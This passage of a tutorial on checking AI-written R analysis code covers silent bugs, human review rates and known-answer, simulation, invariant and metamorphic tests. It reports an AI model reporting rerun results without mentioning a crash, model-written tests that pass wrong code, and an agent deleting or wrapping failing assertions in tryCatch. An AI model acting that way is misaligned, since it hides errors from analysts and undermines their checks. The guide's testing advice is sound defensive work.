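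### Why a wrong result looks right

The 184 missing eyes were 3% of the group, and leaving them out hardly changed the median time to good vision. Someone who knew the published median could have compared it with the model's and found nothing wrong. The wrong hazard ratios, from 1.22 to 1.33, are also believable because they support the same broad conclusion as the correct ones, that eyes with better vision at the start reach good vision sooner.

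A right number can look wrong, too. The Code runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 because they measured vision in single letters. Over five letters, that becomes:

1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436

This is almost exactly the published value. An analyst who judged by closeness to 1.434 would have rejected 1.075 and accepted 1.329, which came from the wrong formula.

The model's written summary is little help in finding errors, because it usually repeats the number the code computed, whether or not that number is right. Wu and colleagues compared each summary line by line with the record of its run, and the figures matched in nearly all of them, so made-up figures seem to be rare. In the run with too many rows, the code also reversed the direction of another hazard ratio. The model wrote that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time and called this paradoxical, but didn't treat it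 as a reason to look for a bug.

A summary may describe results from a different version of the script than the one the reader has. After the Chat script crashed, the model corrected the code, ran it again and reported the new results without mentioning the crash, so a reader could not check those results by reading the original script.

People also look for errors less when a result matches what they expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants used Stata, R or Python to analyse data from an imaginary school programme. The file recorded missing test scores as 99, as documented, and anyone who treated the 99s as real scores would get the wrong estimate of the programme's effect.

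All the applicants first saw six real trials of similar programmes, with benefits between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. The imaginary programme had almost no effect. At random, half of the applicants received data in which the mistake made the programme appear to have a benefit of about 0.15, as they had been led to expect. For the other half, the mistake made it appear to cause a harm of about 0.16.

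Among the applicants who had shown they could run a regression, 7.8% found the mistake when it gave the expected result and 8.8% when it gave the surprising one. The applicants then analysed a second set of data, in which the half who had seen the expected result got the surprising one, and vice versa. Using both sets, Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result made people about 18% more likely to find the error. The difference is only 1.4 percentage points and is borderline statistically significant.

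The low rates are more striking than the difference between them. More than nine in ten applicants missed the mistake even when the result contradicted all six trials. They were checking their own work during a job application, so someone reviewing a model's code with more time may do better. Even so, a surprising result is not enough to make most people find the cause.

### Why faulty code reads well

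Agents tend to write long scripts. The Bluecology blog shows one of about 30 lines that GitHub Copilot wrote to load seven packages. It includes its own installation function, two loops and a series of progress messages, although seven calls to `library()` would have been enough. The blog argues that small but important mistakes are easy to miss in so much code, and that a typical R user can't be expected to interpret hundreds of lines of it.

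Much of the extra code is there to keep the script running, and that can turn a loud failure into a silent one. This example uses `arm_diff()` again, the function for the difference in mean score:

```r
tryCatch(
  visits |> filter(sight == "A") |> arm_diff(),
  error = function(e) 0
)
#> 0
```

The script misspells the column name `site` as `sight`, so R would normally stop with an error. But `tryCatch()` catches the error and returns 0, so the script reports that the drug has no effect when the correct difference is 4. The error handling makes the code look more careful to a reader in a hurry.

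Comments can mislead as well, because a model writes them to describe what the code should do:

```r
# Low: under 10. High: 10 or more.
visits |>
  mutate(band = cut(score, c(0, 10, 20),
                    labels = c("low", "high"))) |>
  count(band)
#>   band n
#> 1  low 3
#> 2 high 4
#> 3 <NA> 1
```

Only two visits have scores under 10, but the code counts three. By default, `cut()` includes the upper end of each band and leaves out the lower end, so a score of exactly 10 goes into the low band. The code doesn't show this rule, and the comment states the opposite. The counts add up to eight visits, including the one with a missing score, so the output looks fine too.

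A reader who knows about the rule might add `right = FALSE`, which puts 10 in the high band. But the top band then excludes its upper limit, so the visit with a score of 20 becomes `NA`. Also changing the limits to `c(0, 10, Inf)` gives the correct counts, two low and five high.

Missing lines are the hardest faults to see. In the `visits` script that lacked a filter for sites A and B, every line was sensible. To notice the omission, a reader has to check the code for each part of the request.

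### How many errors do readers find?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) provides the clearest measurement, though it studied ordinary software rather than data analysis. It collected 72 reviews from 29 people of small Java and Python programs with planted faults. The reviewers could run the programs and their tests, yet those who worked without help found a median of 50% of the planted faults. Seeing a review by ChatGPT first did not raise that figure.

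If an analyst also caught half of all silent failures, and never rejected a correct script, the share of the agent's accepted scripts that were wrong would fall from 3% to about 1.5%. That would be well worth the effort. If the analyst caught only 8%, roughly the rate among the World Bank applicants, the share would fall to 2.8%. Analysis code could be harder to review than these programs, because the reader often doesn't know what the right output looks like.

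In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave teams of about three researchers the data and the R or Stata code behind published articles, including some with errors that the organisers already knew about. The teams had seven hours to reproduce some results, look for errors and propose further checks. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, meaning ones that could affect the article's claims, and 1.00 minor ones. Teams that worked with ChatGPT found an average of 0.74 major errors, but they used models from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment does show that careful reading is slow, since a small team needed most of a working day to find fewer than two major errors.

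Several readers can miss the same fault. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 student projects from a graduate time series course at the University of Michigan. The projects used pomp, an R package for fitting models of processes such as epidemics. About five students reviewed each project with access to its code, and the instructor added comments.

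Even so, the reviews did not mention some cases in which code ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity. An AI reviewer later pointed these out. In one kind of case, a disease model counted recoveries when the analysis needed new infections. In another, the code evaluated a model on simulated data instead of the real data. Some reviewers may have noticed such problems without reporting them, but the project's author would still not have learned of them from the reviews.

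People who can't read code can also miss flaws in a plain-language description of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of eight analyses done by a model. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who were best at finding them. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They overlooked missing steps more often than explicit mistakes. Five of the ten noticed that the model had tested only a price of $1,000 when the task was to study prices from $800 to $1,200.

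### What reading can catch

A reader can bring in knowledge that is in neither the script nor the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience check a model's work. One participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to show the Bollywood films with the highest return on investment, and knew at once that something was wrong. An automated test would have caught this only if someone had thought beforehand to check each film's origin.

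Other participants found errors by following the steps. Two read the model's explanation of an analysis of flights and noticed that the model had filtered the data in the wrong order. But explanations also misled people. One participant used the model's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. Both the result and the expectation were wrong because they came from the same faulty reasoning. Writing down an expected result before reading the model's explanation is safer.

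The student reviewers in Michigan were good at judging what an analysis meant. Lee and colleagues list 271 problems that people raised and all four versions of their AI reviewer missed. More than half concerned the interpretation of results or the argument of the report. For example, some authors rejected a hypothesis and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the same p-value. Reviewers also noticed that one set of share prices wasn't adjusted for stock splits, which lower the price of a share without any loss to the shareholder. Even code without errors can calculate a meaningless return from such prices.

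Reading works best when the reader has something specific to compare the code with. The mistake with the injections in the London study is hard to see in the hazard ratio, but comparing the regression formula with the plan makes it obvious. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the formula, the rules for including patients and the number of rows. In an R script, these are the formula in a call such as `lm()`, the conditions inside `filter()`, and the output of `nrow()` after each join or filter. An analyst with little time should read those lines first.

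Having the model set out its work in numbered steps also helps. When Virk and Liu did this in a second survey, eight of nine people noticed that the model had tested only one price, compared with five of ten before. The groups were small, and the format made much less difference for other flaws. Adding two alternatives to each step reduced the figure to four of nine, perhaps because people found the alternatives too technical. A short list of steps is probably better than a long justification of each one, and the reader still has to check that the code follows the listed steps.

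## Which tests catch a bug that runs without error?

A test runs code on a case where the analyst already knows something about the correct result, and raises an error if the output contradicts it. The analyst might know the exact answer for a small table, the effect they built into simulated data, a property that any correct result must have, or how the result should change when the data change.

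To test an analysis on more than one table, the analyst puts it inside a function. The two functions below calculate the difference in mean score at sites A and B. They use `arm_diff()`, which subtracts the placebo mean from the drug mean and ignores missing scores. The second contains the recycling bug:

```r
pooled_diff <- function(d) {
  d |> filter(site %in% c("A", "B")) |> arm_diff()
}
recycled <- function(d) {
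  d |> filter(site == c("A", "B")) |> arm_diff()
}
```

On the `visits` table, `pooled_diff()` returns 2.67 and `recycled()` returns 3. Asking the model for a function from the start is easiest, because splitting a long script into functions later can introduce new mistakes.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs the code on data small or simple enough for the analyst to know the right result beforehand. This table has eight visits:

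```r
tiny <- data.frame(
  id    = 1:8,
  site  = c("A", "A", "A", "B", "B", "B", "B", "C"),
  arm   = c("drug", "placebo", "placebo", "drug",
            "drug", "placebo", "drug", "placebo"),
  score = c(10, 2, 4, 20, 60, 6, NA, 100))
```

At sites A and B, the drug scores are 10, 20 and 60 (mean 30) and the placebo scores are 2, 4 and 6 (mean 4). The means differ by 26.

Most rows are there to expose a particular mistake. Visit 1 has a score of exactly 10, a likely cut-off. Visit 7 has no score but is at a site that counts. Visit 8 is at the wrong site and has a score so high that including it by accident would change the answer a lot. Site C has no drug visits, so one group is empty. The sites also have different numbers of drug and placebo visits, because with equal numbers an average of site averages would equal the pooled mean.

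testthat, the R package that most package developers use for testing, compares the result with the answer worked out by hand:

```r
library(testthat)
test_that("the difference pools sites A and B", {
  expect_equal(pooled_diff(tiny), 26)
})
```

`stopifnot(all.equal(pooled_diff(tiny), 26))` does the same without a package. `stopifnot()` raises an error unless everything inside it is true.

Several of the silent bugs give the wrong answer on this table:

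| Task | Answer by hand | Faulty code | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference at sites A and B | 26 | `site == c("A", "B")` | 10 |
| Difference at sites A and B | 26 | no filter for site | 2 |
| Difference at sites A and B | 26 | average of site averages | 20.5 |
| Number of scores of at least 10 | 4 | `score > 10` | 3 |
| Visits left after removing scores above 15 | 5 | `!(score > 15)` | 4 |
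| Drug visits at site A as a share of all visits | 0.125 | leftover grouping | 0.33 |

The table also shows that the request lacks a rule for missing scores at site A or B. The first script for the `visits` task used `mean(score)` without `na.rm = TRUE` and returned the right answer, because the only missing score was at site C. On `tiny` it returns `NA`. Somebody has to decide how to handle these missing scores before the test can have an expected answer.

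Sometimes the right response to bad data is to return no number at all:

```r
test_that("unusable data do not produce a number", {
  expect_true(is.na(pooled_diff(filter(tiny, arm == "drug"))))
  expect_error(pooled_diff(bind_rows(tiny, tiny[4, ])))
})
```

The first line inside the test removes every placebo visit, and `pooled_diff()` passes because the mean of no values is undefined. The second line adds a copy of visit 4 and checks that the function throws an error. `pooled_diff()` fails this check because it counts the visit twice and returns 23.5. Adding `stopifnot(!anyDuplicated(d$id))` as the first line of the function fixes this. If the script joins a second table, such as the patients' ages, the test version of that table should list one patient twice and omit another.

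The comparison should be strict, like that of `expect_equal()`, which allows only for the tiny rounding errors of computer arithmetic. A test that rounded to the nearest whole number would accept the recycling bug's answer of 3 on the `visits` table, because the correct answer, 2.67, also rounds to 3. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which a smaller tolerance made tests better at detecting faults.

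The Dementia Researcher guide also recommends testing code against a known answer. Analysts who already use dummy data to protect privacy can add the awkward rows to that data and use the same table for testing.

### Where the expected answer comes from

It is tempting to run the model's code on the small table and save whatever it returns as the expected answer. With the recycling bug, that produces this test:

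```r
expect_equal(recycled(tiny), 10)
```

A test that compares the result with the code's own earlier output will pass for as long as the bug is there. It can show that a later edit changed the result, but not that the result was ever right. The same problem arises, but is harder to notice, when a model writes both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misreading of the request.

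*Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 tasks that involved joining, filtering and summarising tables in PySpark, a Python tool for large data sets. The model wrote a plan, the code and the tests. On the first attempt, 22 of the 30 programs passed the model's own tests. After the model revised its work in response to failed tests, 29 passed, and when it also checked its work against a list of the task's requirements, all 30 did. None of the programs matched the reference answer in any version.

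The score of zero makes the code look worse than it was, because the reference answers used some column names and number formats that the tasks hadn't specified. But when the researchers ignored differences in names, number types and row order, 27 of the 30 final programs still failed. In a repeat of ten tasks, one program passed all 16 of its tests even though it used the wrong price column and inflated monthly sales about 50-fold.

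In another task, a test covered the faulty calculation and still passed. The program used the wrong price formula, but the test data had values so small that the right and wrong formulas gave the same ratios. Liu and colleagues recommend test data that give different results under the likely alternatives, such as keys without a match for a join, different values in two price columns, and more than one group for a summary. They also suggest working out the expected results from the request before looking at the code, and keeping those results fixed while the model revises the code.

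An analyst can still have a model write the tests, as long as the number 26 comes from a person with a calculator or another source that doesn't depend on the script. A model that works out the number itself may get it wrong. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran tests written by three older models, including GPT-4o, on existing code for standard programming problems and found that many of the tests expected the wrong result. When a test fails, the analyst therefore has to check the test's arithmetic as well as the code.

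### Simulated data with a known effect

A confidence interval from a complicated model is impractical to calculate by hand, but the analyst can generate data with a chosen effect, run the script on them, and see whether it recovers that effect. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) lists checking code among the uses of simulation, along with reassurance "that no large error has been made".

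A single simulated data set isn't enough, because the estimate will miss the true effect chosen for the simulation by some random amount even if the code is correct. The analyst has to repeat the simulation many times and check that the estimates centre on that effect and that the 95% confidence intervals contain it about 95% of the time. The percentage of intervals that contain it is called the coverage.

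Take the script from Singh and colleagues whose comment promised standard errors clustered by village, while the code used a kind that ignores the villages. The ordinary standard errors from `lm()` ignore them too, so they can show what such a mistake does. This function simulates a trial in 40 villages with 21 people each, where everyone in a village gets the same treatment:

```r
simulate_trial <- function(effect) {
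  village <- rep(1:40, each = 21)
  treated <- village %% 2
  score <- 10 + effect * treated +
    rnorm(40, sd = sqrt(0.15))[village] +
    rnorm(840, sd = sqrt(0.85))
  data.frame(village, treated, score)
}
```

`rnorm()` draws random numbers. The first draw gives each village its own shift up or down, which accounts for 15% of the variation in scores within each treatment group. The second gives each person one. The next step is to run the faulty analysis on 1,000 simulated trials, each with a true effect of 2:

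```r
runs <- replicate(1000, {
  fit <- lm(score ~ treated, data = simulate_trial(effect = 2))
  ci  <- confint(fit)["treated", ]
  c(estimate = coef(fit)[["treated"]],
    covered  = ci[[1]] < 2 && 2 < ci[[2]])
})
rowMeans(runs)
```

The average estimate comes out very close to 2, so a test of the estimate alone would pass. But the intervals contain 2 in only about 67% of the trials. The reason is that 21 people from one village provide less information than 21 unrelated people. For villages of *m* people, where a share *ρ* of the variation lies between villages, the true variance of the estimate exceeds the one `lm()` assumes by a factor of:

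1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 20 × 0.15 = 4

The true standard error is the square root of that, or twice the reported one. The intervals are therefore half as wide as they should be, which reduces their coverage to 67%. One correction is to average the scores in each village and run the regression on the 40 averages, which brings the coverage back to 95%. This works here because the villages are all the same size.

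Even a correct script won't give exactly 95% in 1,000 runs, since the runs are a random sample. The typical size of this random error, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000) ≈ 0.007

The standard error of the measured coverage is 0.7 percentage points, so a correct script will usually have a measured coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. A result of 94% is therefore no cause for concern, but 67% is far outside the range. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. simhelpers, an R package for simulation studies, helps calculate this error for coverage and other performance measures.

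Simulation misses some bugs that a table of eight rows would catch. If the rows of a simulated trial are in random order, the recycling bug keeps a random half of the visits, so the estimates still centre on the true effect and the intervals still have the right coverage. The intervals are about 40% wider than they should be, but the analyst won't notice this without also checking how many rows the script used.

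The simulation also has to contain the feature that the script handles badly. If the analyst leaves out the village shifts, the faulty analysis passes with 95% coverage. Similarly, a simulated table without duplicated patients can't show how the script handles them.

### Invariants and assertions

An invariant is a condition that every correct result must meet. Unlike the tests described so far, an invariant check works on the real data, because the analyst doesn't need to know the correct answer. The check can stay in the script as an assertion, a line that stops the script if a condition is false.

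Shares of a whole must sum to 1, for example. Here is the calculation with leftover grouping again, followed by an assertion:

```r
shares <- visits |>
  group_by(site, arm) |>
  summarise(n = n()) |>
  mutate(share = n / sum(n))

stopifnot(all.equal(sum(shares$share), 1))
#> Error: sum(shares$share) and 1 are not equal
```

The shares add up to 3, because the script made them sum to 1 within each of the three sites.

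For filters, the most useful check is on the number of rows. The analyst can count the visits at each site first and compare:

```r
n_site <- table(visits$site)
ab <- visits |> filter(site == c("A", "B"))

stopifnot(nrow(ab) == sum(n_site[c("A", "B")]))
```

The filter should keep six rows but keeps four, so the script stops. Checking instead that the rows kept and the rows removed add up to the whole table would miss this recycling bug, because `site == c("A", "B")` keeps four rows and `site != c("A", "B")` keeps the other four. That check does catch the filter `!(score > 15)`, which keeps five rows while `score > 15` keeps two, for a total of seven rows out of eight.

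Subgroup totals should also add up. Multiplying each arm's mean by its number of scores gives that arm's total, and the two arms' totals across sites A and B must sum to 80. The script that averages site averages gets means of 16 for drug and 11 for placebo. With three scores in each arm, the totals are 48 and 33, which add up to 81 instead of 80.

For joins, the `relationship` argument already works as an assertion against duplicated patients, but it needs other checks beside it:

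```r
with_age <- ab |>
  left_join(ages, by = "id", relationship = "many-to-one")

stopifnot(nrow(with_age) == nrow(ab), !anyNA(with_age$age))
```

The second check is necessary because `relationship` doesn't detect rows that have no match, as tidyverse's *Mutating joins* explains. Setting `unmatched = "error"` doesn't help, because in a left join it only raises an error for ages without a visit. A visit without an age stays in the result with a missing age, which `anyNA()` detects.

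Language models are poor at noticing such conflicts by themselves. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models questions about tables altered so that no answer was possible. It gave full marks for refusing to answer or asking for clarification for the right reason, and half marks for mentioning the problem but answering anyway. The models earned 16.5% of the possible marks when information was missing, but less than 0.5% when the files contained conflicting values for the same fact or the same heading on two different columns. A patient with two different ages is a conflict of this kind, which one line of R can reliably detect.

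Assertions about the data can go at the top of a script. The assertr package has functions that fit into a pipeline:

```r
library(assertr)
visits |>
  assert(is_uniq, id) |>
  assert(in_set("drug", "placebo"), arm) |>
  assert(within_bounds(0, 30), score)
```

These lines check that no patient number repeats, that the treatment column has no odd spellings such as "Drug", and that the scores lie between 0 and 30. If a check fails, the script stops and lists the offending rows; otherwise, the table continues to the next step. The pointblank package has similar checks and can also report how many rows failed each one. A range check would have exposed the 99s that most of the World Bank's job applicants mistook for real scores, if 99 was outside the possible range.

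*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much automatic checks of this kind help, using a system that inspects an agent's operations on tables before and after running them. For example, if the agent filters for "United States" but the full list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the filter and shows the agent the list. In one task, an existing agent called DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every row of one with every row of the other and got 25 rows. The paper's system refused to run such a join without a key.

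Over 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and the new system made 289. Part of the improvement came from a better search of the files. With its checks and their feedback turned off, the new system made 377, so the checks and feedback prevented roughly 88.

The checks worked much better against some errors than others. Among the answers each system delivered, the share with a faulty transformation, such as a bad join, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while the share that used the wrong data or the wrong selection of rows fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A join that turns ten rows into 25 breaks a general rule, but a filter for the wrong year doesn't, so only a check based on the request can catch it.

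A result can pass an invariant check and still be wrong. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function. Its output must be in order, but a function that loses half of the numbers can pass that check. Likewise, shares calculated from the wrong rows still sum to 1.

When a `stopifnot()` assertion stops a script, an agent may delete the assertion or wrap it in `tryCatch()` to get the script running again. After an agent revises a script, the analyst should check that every assertion is still there and unchanged.

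### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs the code twice, on the original data and on a changed version, and checks whether the result responds as it should. The analyst doesn't need to know either answer. Sorting the table shouldn't change a difference in means, for example:

```r
recycled(visits)
#> 3
visits |> arrange(arm) |> recycled()
#> 0

pooled_diff(visits)
#> 2.666667
visits |> arrange(arm) |> pooled_diff()
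#> 2.666667
```

When `arrange()` sorts the rows, the faulty function's answer falls from 3 to 0, while the correct function's answer stays the same. Reordering also exposes the bug in the script that attached a list of treatment arms to the scores by position. That script gives −1 on the original table and 1 when the rows of `visits` are reversed.

Another test is to add rows that should make no difference, such as an extreme score at site C:

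```r
extra <- data.frame(id = 9, site = "C", arm = "drug", score = 100)

visits |> bind_rows(extra) |> pooled_diff()
#> 2.666667
visits |> bind_rows(extra) |> arm_diff()
#> 24.75
```

Calling `arm_diff()` directly skips the site filter. The result rises from 3.42 to 24.75, so the script must be using visits from site C.

Rescaling the data is a useful test when the result should change in proportion. Multiplying every score in the file by 10 should also multiply the difference by 10. The script that turned text into factor positions instead of scores returns −1 both before and after, because rescaling doesn't change the alphabetical order of the scores. If the script contains a fixed cut-off, such as `score >= 10`, the analyst has to rescale that too.

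Swapping the labels "drug" and "placebo" should reverse the sign of the difference in means but leave its size the same. Suppose a script filters for sites A and B when it calculates the drug mean but not the placebo mean. It returns 14.67 − 11.25 = 3.42 with the original labels and 12 − 14.67 = −2.67 with the labels swapped. The sizes don't match, which shows that the script treats the two arms differently.

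It is also possible to turn part of an analysis plan into a metamorphic test. The plan for the trial was to pool sites A and B without adjusting for site, so it shouldn't matter which of the two sites a visit belongs to. The analyst can move visit 3 from A to B and run everything again:

| Analysis | Original data | Visit 3 moved to site B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference (the plan) | 2.67 | 2.67 |
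| Average of site averages | 5 | 4 |
| Regression that adjusts for site | 5 | 8 |

Both of the analyses that depart from the plan give themselves away.

A changed answer doesn't always mean a bug. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that the expected relation may not apply to the data in the test. For example, a script that calculates the change since the previous visit should give a different answer when someone shuffles the visits. Before running the test, the analyst has to decide which changes to the data should affect the answer.

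Researchers have used metamorphic tests on scientific software for years because the right output is often unknown. *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes tests that shuffle, duplicate or remove the DNA fragments that a program matches to a genome. In *A partial oracle for uniformity statistics* (2019), Patel and Hierons used the method on code for statistical tests of whether values are evenly spread. In *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, Poon, Kuo and colleagues adapted it for spreadsheet users with no technical training.

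Luu, Lau and colleagues (2021) made the most relevant measurement for statistics in *Testing Multiple Linear Regression Systems with Metamorphic Testing*. They made thousands of versions of five linear regression programs, each with one small planted bug, and discarded those that wouldn't compile or seemed to behave just like the original, which left 4,430. They then applied 11 metamorphic tests, each on 100 random data sets, and counted how often a test exposed a bug in versions that still returned normal-looking numbers.

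| Change to the data | Expected effect on the regression | How often it exposed a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Add a point that lies on the fitted line | none | 49% |
| Multiply an explanatory variable by a constant | its coefficient shrinks by the same factor | 43% |
| Swap two explanatory variables | their coefficients swap | 30% |
| Reorder the rows | none | 14% |
| Reverse the sign of the outcome | all coefficients change sign | 9% |

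The average over all 11 tests was 32%. Reordering the rows is the easiest test to write and was one of the weakest. The percentages don't carry over directly to R scripts, because the planted bugs were inside the regression calculation. An analyst who calls `lm()` relies on code that people have used for decades, so mistakes are more likely to be in the filters and joins before it. Reordering may catch more bugs there, since matching rows by position is a common source of error in R.

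The research also suggests that a few different tests are enough to be worthwhile. *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) describes university students with very little training who devised metamorphic tests for five Java programs with planted faults. A few diverse tests found almost as many faults as comparing the output with that of a correct program. Earlier studies that the article reviews found that metamorphic tests consistently caught more faults than assertions, though they can take more time because the program has to run more than once.

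Shi and colleagues offer a hint about which changes to try first when testing AI-written analyses. They altered tables without changing the right answer, then asked the models the same question again. Reordering rows or columns rarely led to a wrong answer. For all eight models, the most damaging change was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations. Because the models wrote a new analysis each time, this measures the models rather than any one script. But it suggests that the extra rows in a test should include a "total" line or an entry for a test patient, since real files often contain them.

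### Testing on many random tables

All these checks depend on the table that the analyst happens to use. Property-based testing removes some of that dependence by generating many random inputs and checking the same property on each. In R, a short loop is enough:

```r
for (i in 1:1000) {
  d <- data.frame(
    id    = 1:20,
    site  = sample(c("A", "B", "C"), 20, replace = TRUE),
    arm   = sample(c("drug", "placebo"), 20, replace = TRUE),
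    score = sample(c(0:30, NA), 20, replace = TRUE))
  stopifnot(all.equal(pooled_diff(d), pooled_diff(arrange(d, arm))))
}
```

`sample()` picks values at random, so some tables contain missing scores, and a few may lack a whole treatment arm at sites A and B. The loop gets through all 1,000 tables with `pooled_diff()` but stops almost immediately with `recycled()`.

Language models can write such tests for large programs. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write them for ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs to the maintainers. Others had also reported 44 of these bugs. The maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and rejected 3. The agent took the property from the program's documentation in 78% of the tests. An analysis script has no documentation of that kind, so the analyst has to take the properties from the request.

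Testing with random tables doesn't replace testing with `tiny`. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) found that random searches and hand-picked examples catch different problems in AI-written code. Wide random searches were good at finding unusual inputs, while hand-picked examples were good at checking specific boundaries.

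### Which test catches which bug

This table applies the tests above to 13 silent bugs. The simulated data are a clean trial without duplicates or missing values.

| Bug | Known answer | Simulation | Invariant | Metamorphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `site == c("A", "B")` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No filter for site | yes | depends | yes | yes |
| `score > 10` for "at least 10" | yes | no | depends | no |
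| Missing scores labelled "low" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shares with leftover grouping | yes | no | yes | no |
| Average of site averages | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Patient listed twice in `ages` | yes | no | yes | no |
| Patient lost in an inner join | yes | no | yes | no |
| Arms attached by position | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Placebo minus drug | yes | yes | no | no |
| Regression adjusts for site | yes | no | no | yes |
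| Interval ignores villages | no | yes | no | no |
| Nights without nests left out | no | no | no | no |

Simulation catches the missing filter only if the simulated effect at site C differs from the effect at A and B. An invariant catches the boundary mistake if the analyst counts the scores below 10 separately. In `visits`, four scores are above 10 and two are below, so one of the seven is unaccounted for.

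Known-answer tests catch 11 of the 13 bugs, but only because the test table contains the right rows. Without a score of exactly 10, the boundary mistake would pass. This result comes from a carefully written table, so it is weak evidence of how well a table hastily written by a model would do. Invariants catch fewer of these bugs, but they run on the real data, where they can reveal problems that nobody anticipated when writing `tiny`.

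The reversed subtraction passes the metamorphic test because swapping the labels changes the result from −2.67 to 2.67, as it should. Checking the sign against one known answer would catch it. The faulty interval passes the known-answer test because the estimate is right and nobody worked out the interval by hand.

None of the tests catches the turtle-nest bug, because a test author who had only the table would divide by the number of dates in it, as the agent did. Once someone who knows the monitoring schedule adds a night with no nests to the test data, a known-answer test catches the bug easily. Tests will also miss any other misunderstanding that their author shares with the author of the code.

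### When nobody knows the right answer

Some analyses are too complicated to do by hand, even on a small table, so there is no known answer to compare the output with. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) lists what scientists do instead. They compare the output with a second program, a case that has an exact mathematical solution, experimental results or an expert's judgement, and they use metamorphic tests.

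It often helps to simplify the data until the answer is obvious. If every patient has the same score, the estimated effect should be zero. If an analyst copies the drug patients' rows and labels the copies "placebo", the two arms are identical and the difference should again be zero. A complicated model may also reduce to a simple one in a special case. For instance, a weighted mean with equal weights should equal the ordinary mean. But that check would not reveal that `mean()` ignores an invented `weights` argument, whereas a check with unequal weights would. The special case should therefore be one where the likely mistakes give different results.

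Package authors often include a worked example with data on a function's help page. Running the script's version of the calculation on the same data lets you compare its result with a known answer from someone who understands the method.

A metamorphic test could have caught the invented formula in the DNA experiment, where the agent reported −0.348 instead of −0.2185. Because the proper method uses every DNA fragment that covers a position, changing the RNA count of a second fragment that overlaps the first should change the first score. The agent's formula used only the first fragment's counts, so its answer would have stayed at −0.348.

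## Does passing every test mean the code is right?

No, a passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result on that test's data. Wrong code can pass every test if the tests don't check its results closely, or if they use data on which right and wrong code give the same result. It can also pass if whoever wrote the tests misread the request in the same way as whoever wrote the code.

Suppose the clinic keeps its scores in a separate file. The task is to take the visits at sites A and B with a score of at least 10, and find what share of them falls into each combination of site and arm. This function does that correctly:

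```r
high_shares <- function(visits, scores) {
  visits |>
    left_join(scores, by = "id") |>
    filter(site %in% c("A", "B"), score >= 10) |>
    group_by(site, arm) |>
    summarise(n = n()) |>
    ungroup() |>
    mutate(share = n / sum(n))
}
```

The analyst tests it on six invented visits:

```r
test_visits <- data.frame(
  id   = 1:6,
  site = c("A", "A", "A", "B", "B", "C"),
  arm  = c("drug", "drug", "placebo",
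           "drug", "placebo", "placebo"))
test_scores <- data.frame(
  id = 1:6, score = c(12, 15, 8, 20, 14, 5))

test_that("shares are out of all high scores at A and B", {
  result <- high_shares(test_visits, test_scores)
  expect_equal(result$share, c(0.5, 0.25, 0.25))
})
```

Four of these visits are at site A or B and have a score of at least 10. Two are drug visits at A and one is at B in each arm, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the test passes.

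It would also pass if the function said `score > 10`, because none of the test scores is exactly 10.

### Why running every line proves little

The R package covr measures line coverage, the percentage of a program's lines that run at least once during its tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't catch a mistake in a line it never runs. But a line can also run without any test checking what it did, so high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is right.

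A single call to `high_shares()` runs the whole function, so this test has 100% coverage:

```r
result <- high_shares(test_visits, test_scores)
expect_true(is.numeric(result$share))
```

The test checks only that the shares are numbers, so it would pass even if every share were wrong. Coverage is especially uninformative for dplyr code, which applies each condition to a whole column at once. The line with `score >= 10` counts as covered whether or not any score is near 10.

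In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher coverage tended to find more bugs. The strongest correlation, 0.86, was for branch coverage, which counts how many of the code's yes-or-no outcomes the tests exercise. But among sets of tests from the same model, the correlations were typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor predictor of bug detection in every comparison. An analyst with a possibly faulty script and one set of tests can therefore learn little from the coverage figure about whether the tests would catch a bug.

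### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing plants small bugs in code to measure whether the tests detect them. It is unrelated to dplyr's `mutate()`. *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (2015) traces the idea to a class paper by Lipton and the first tool to Timothy Budd in 1980.

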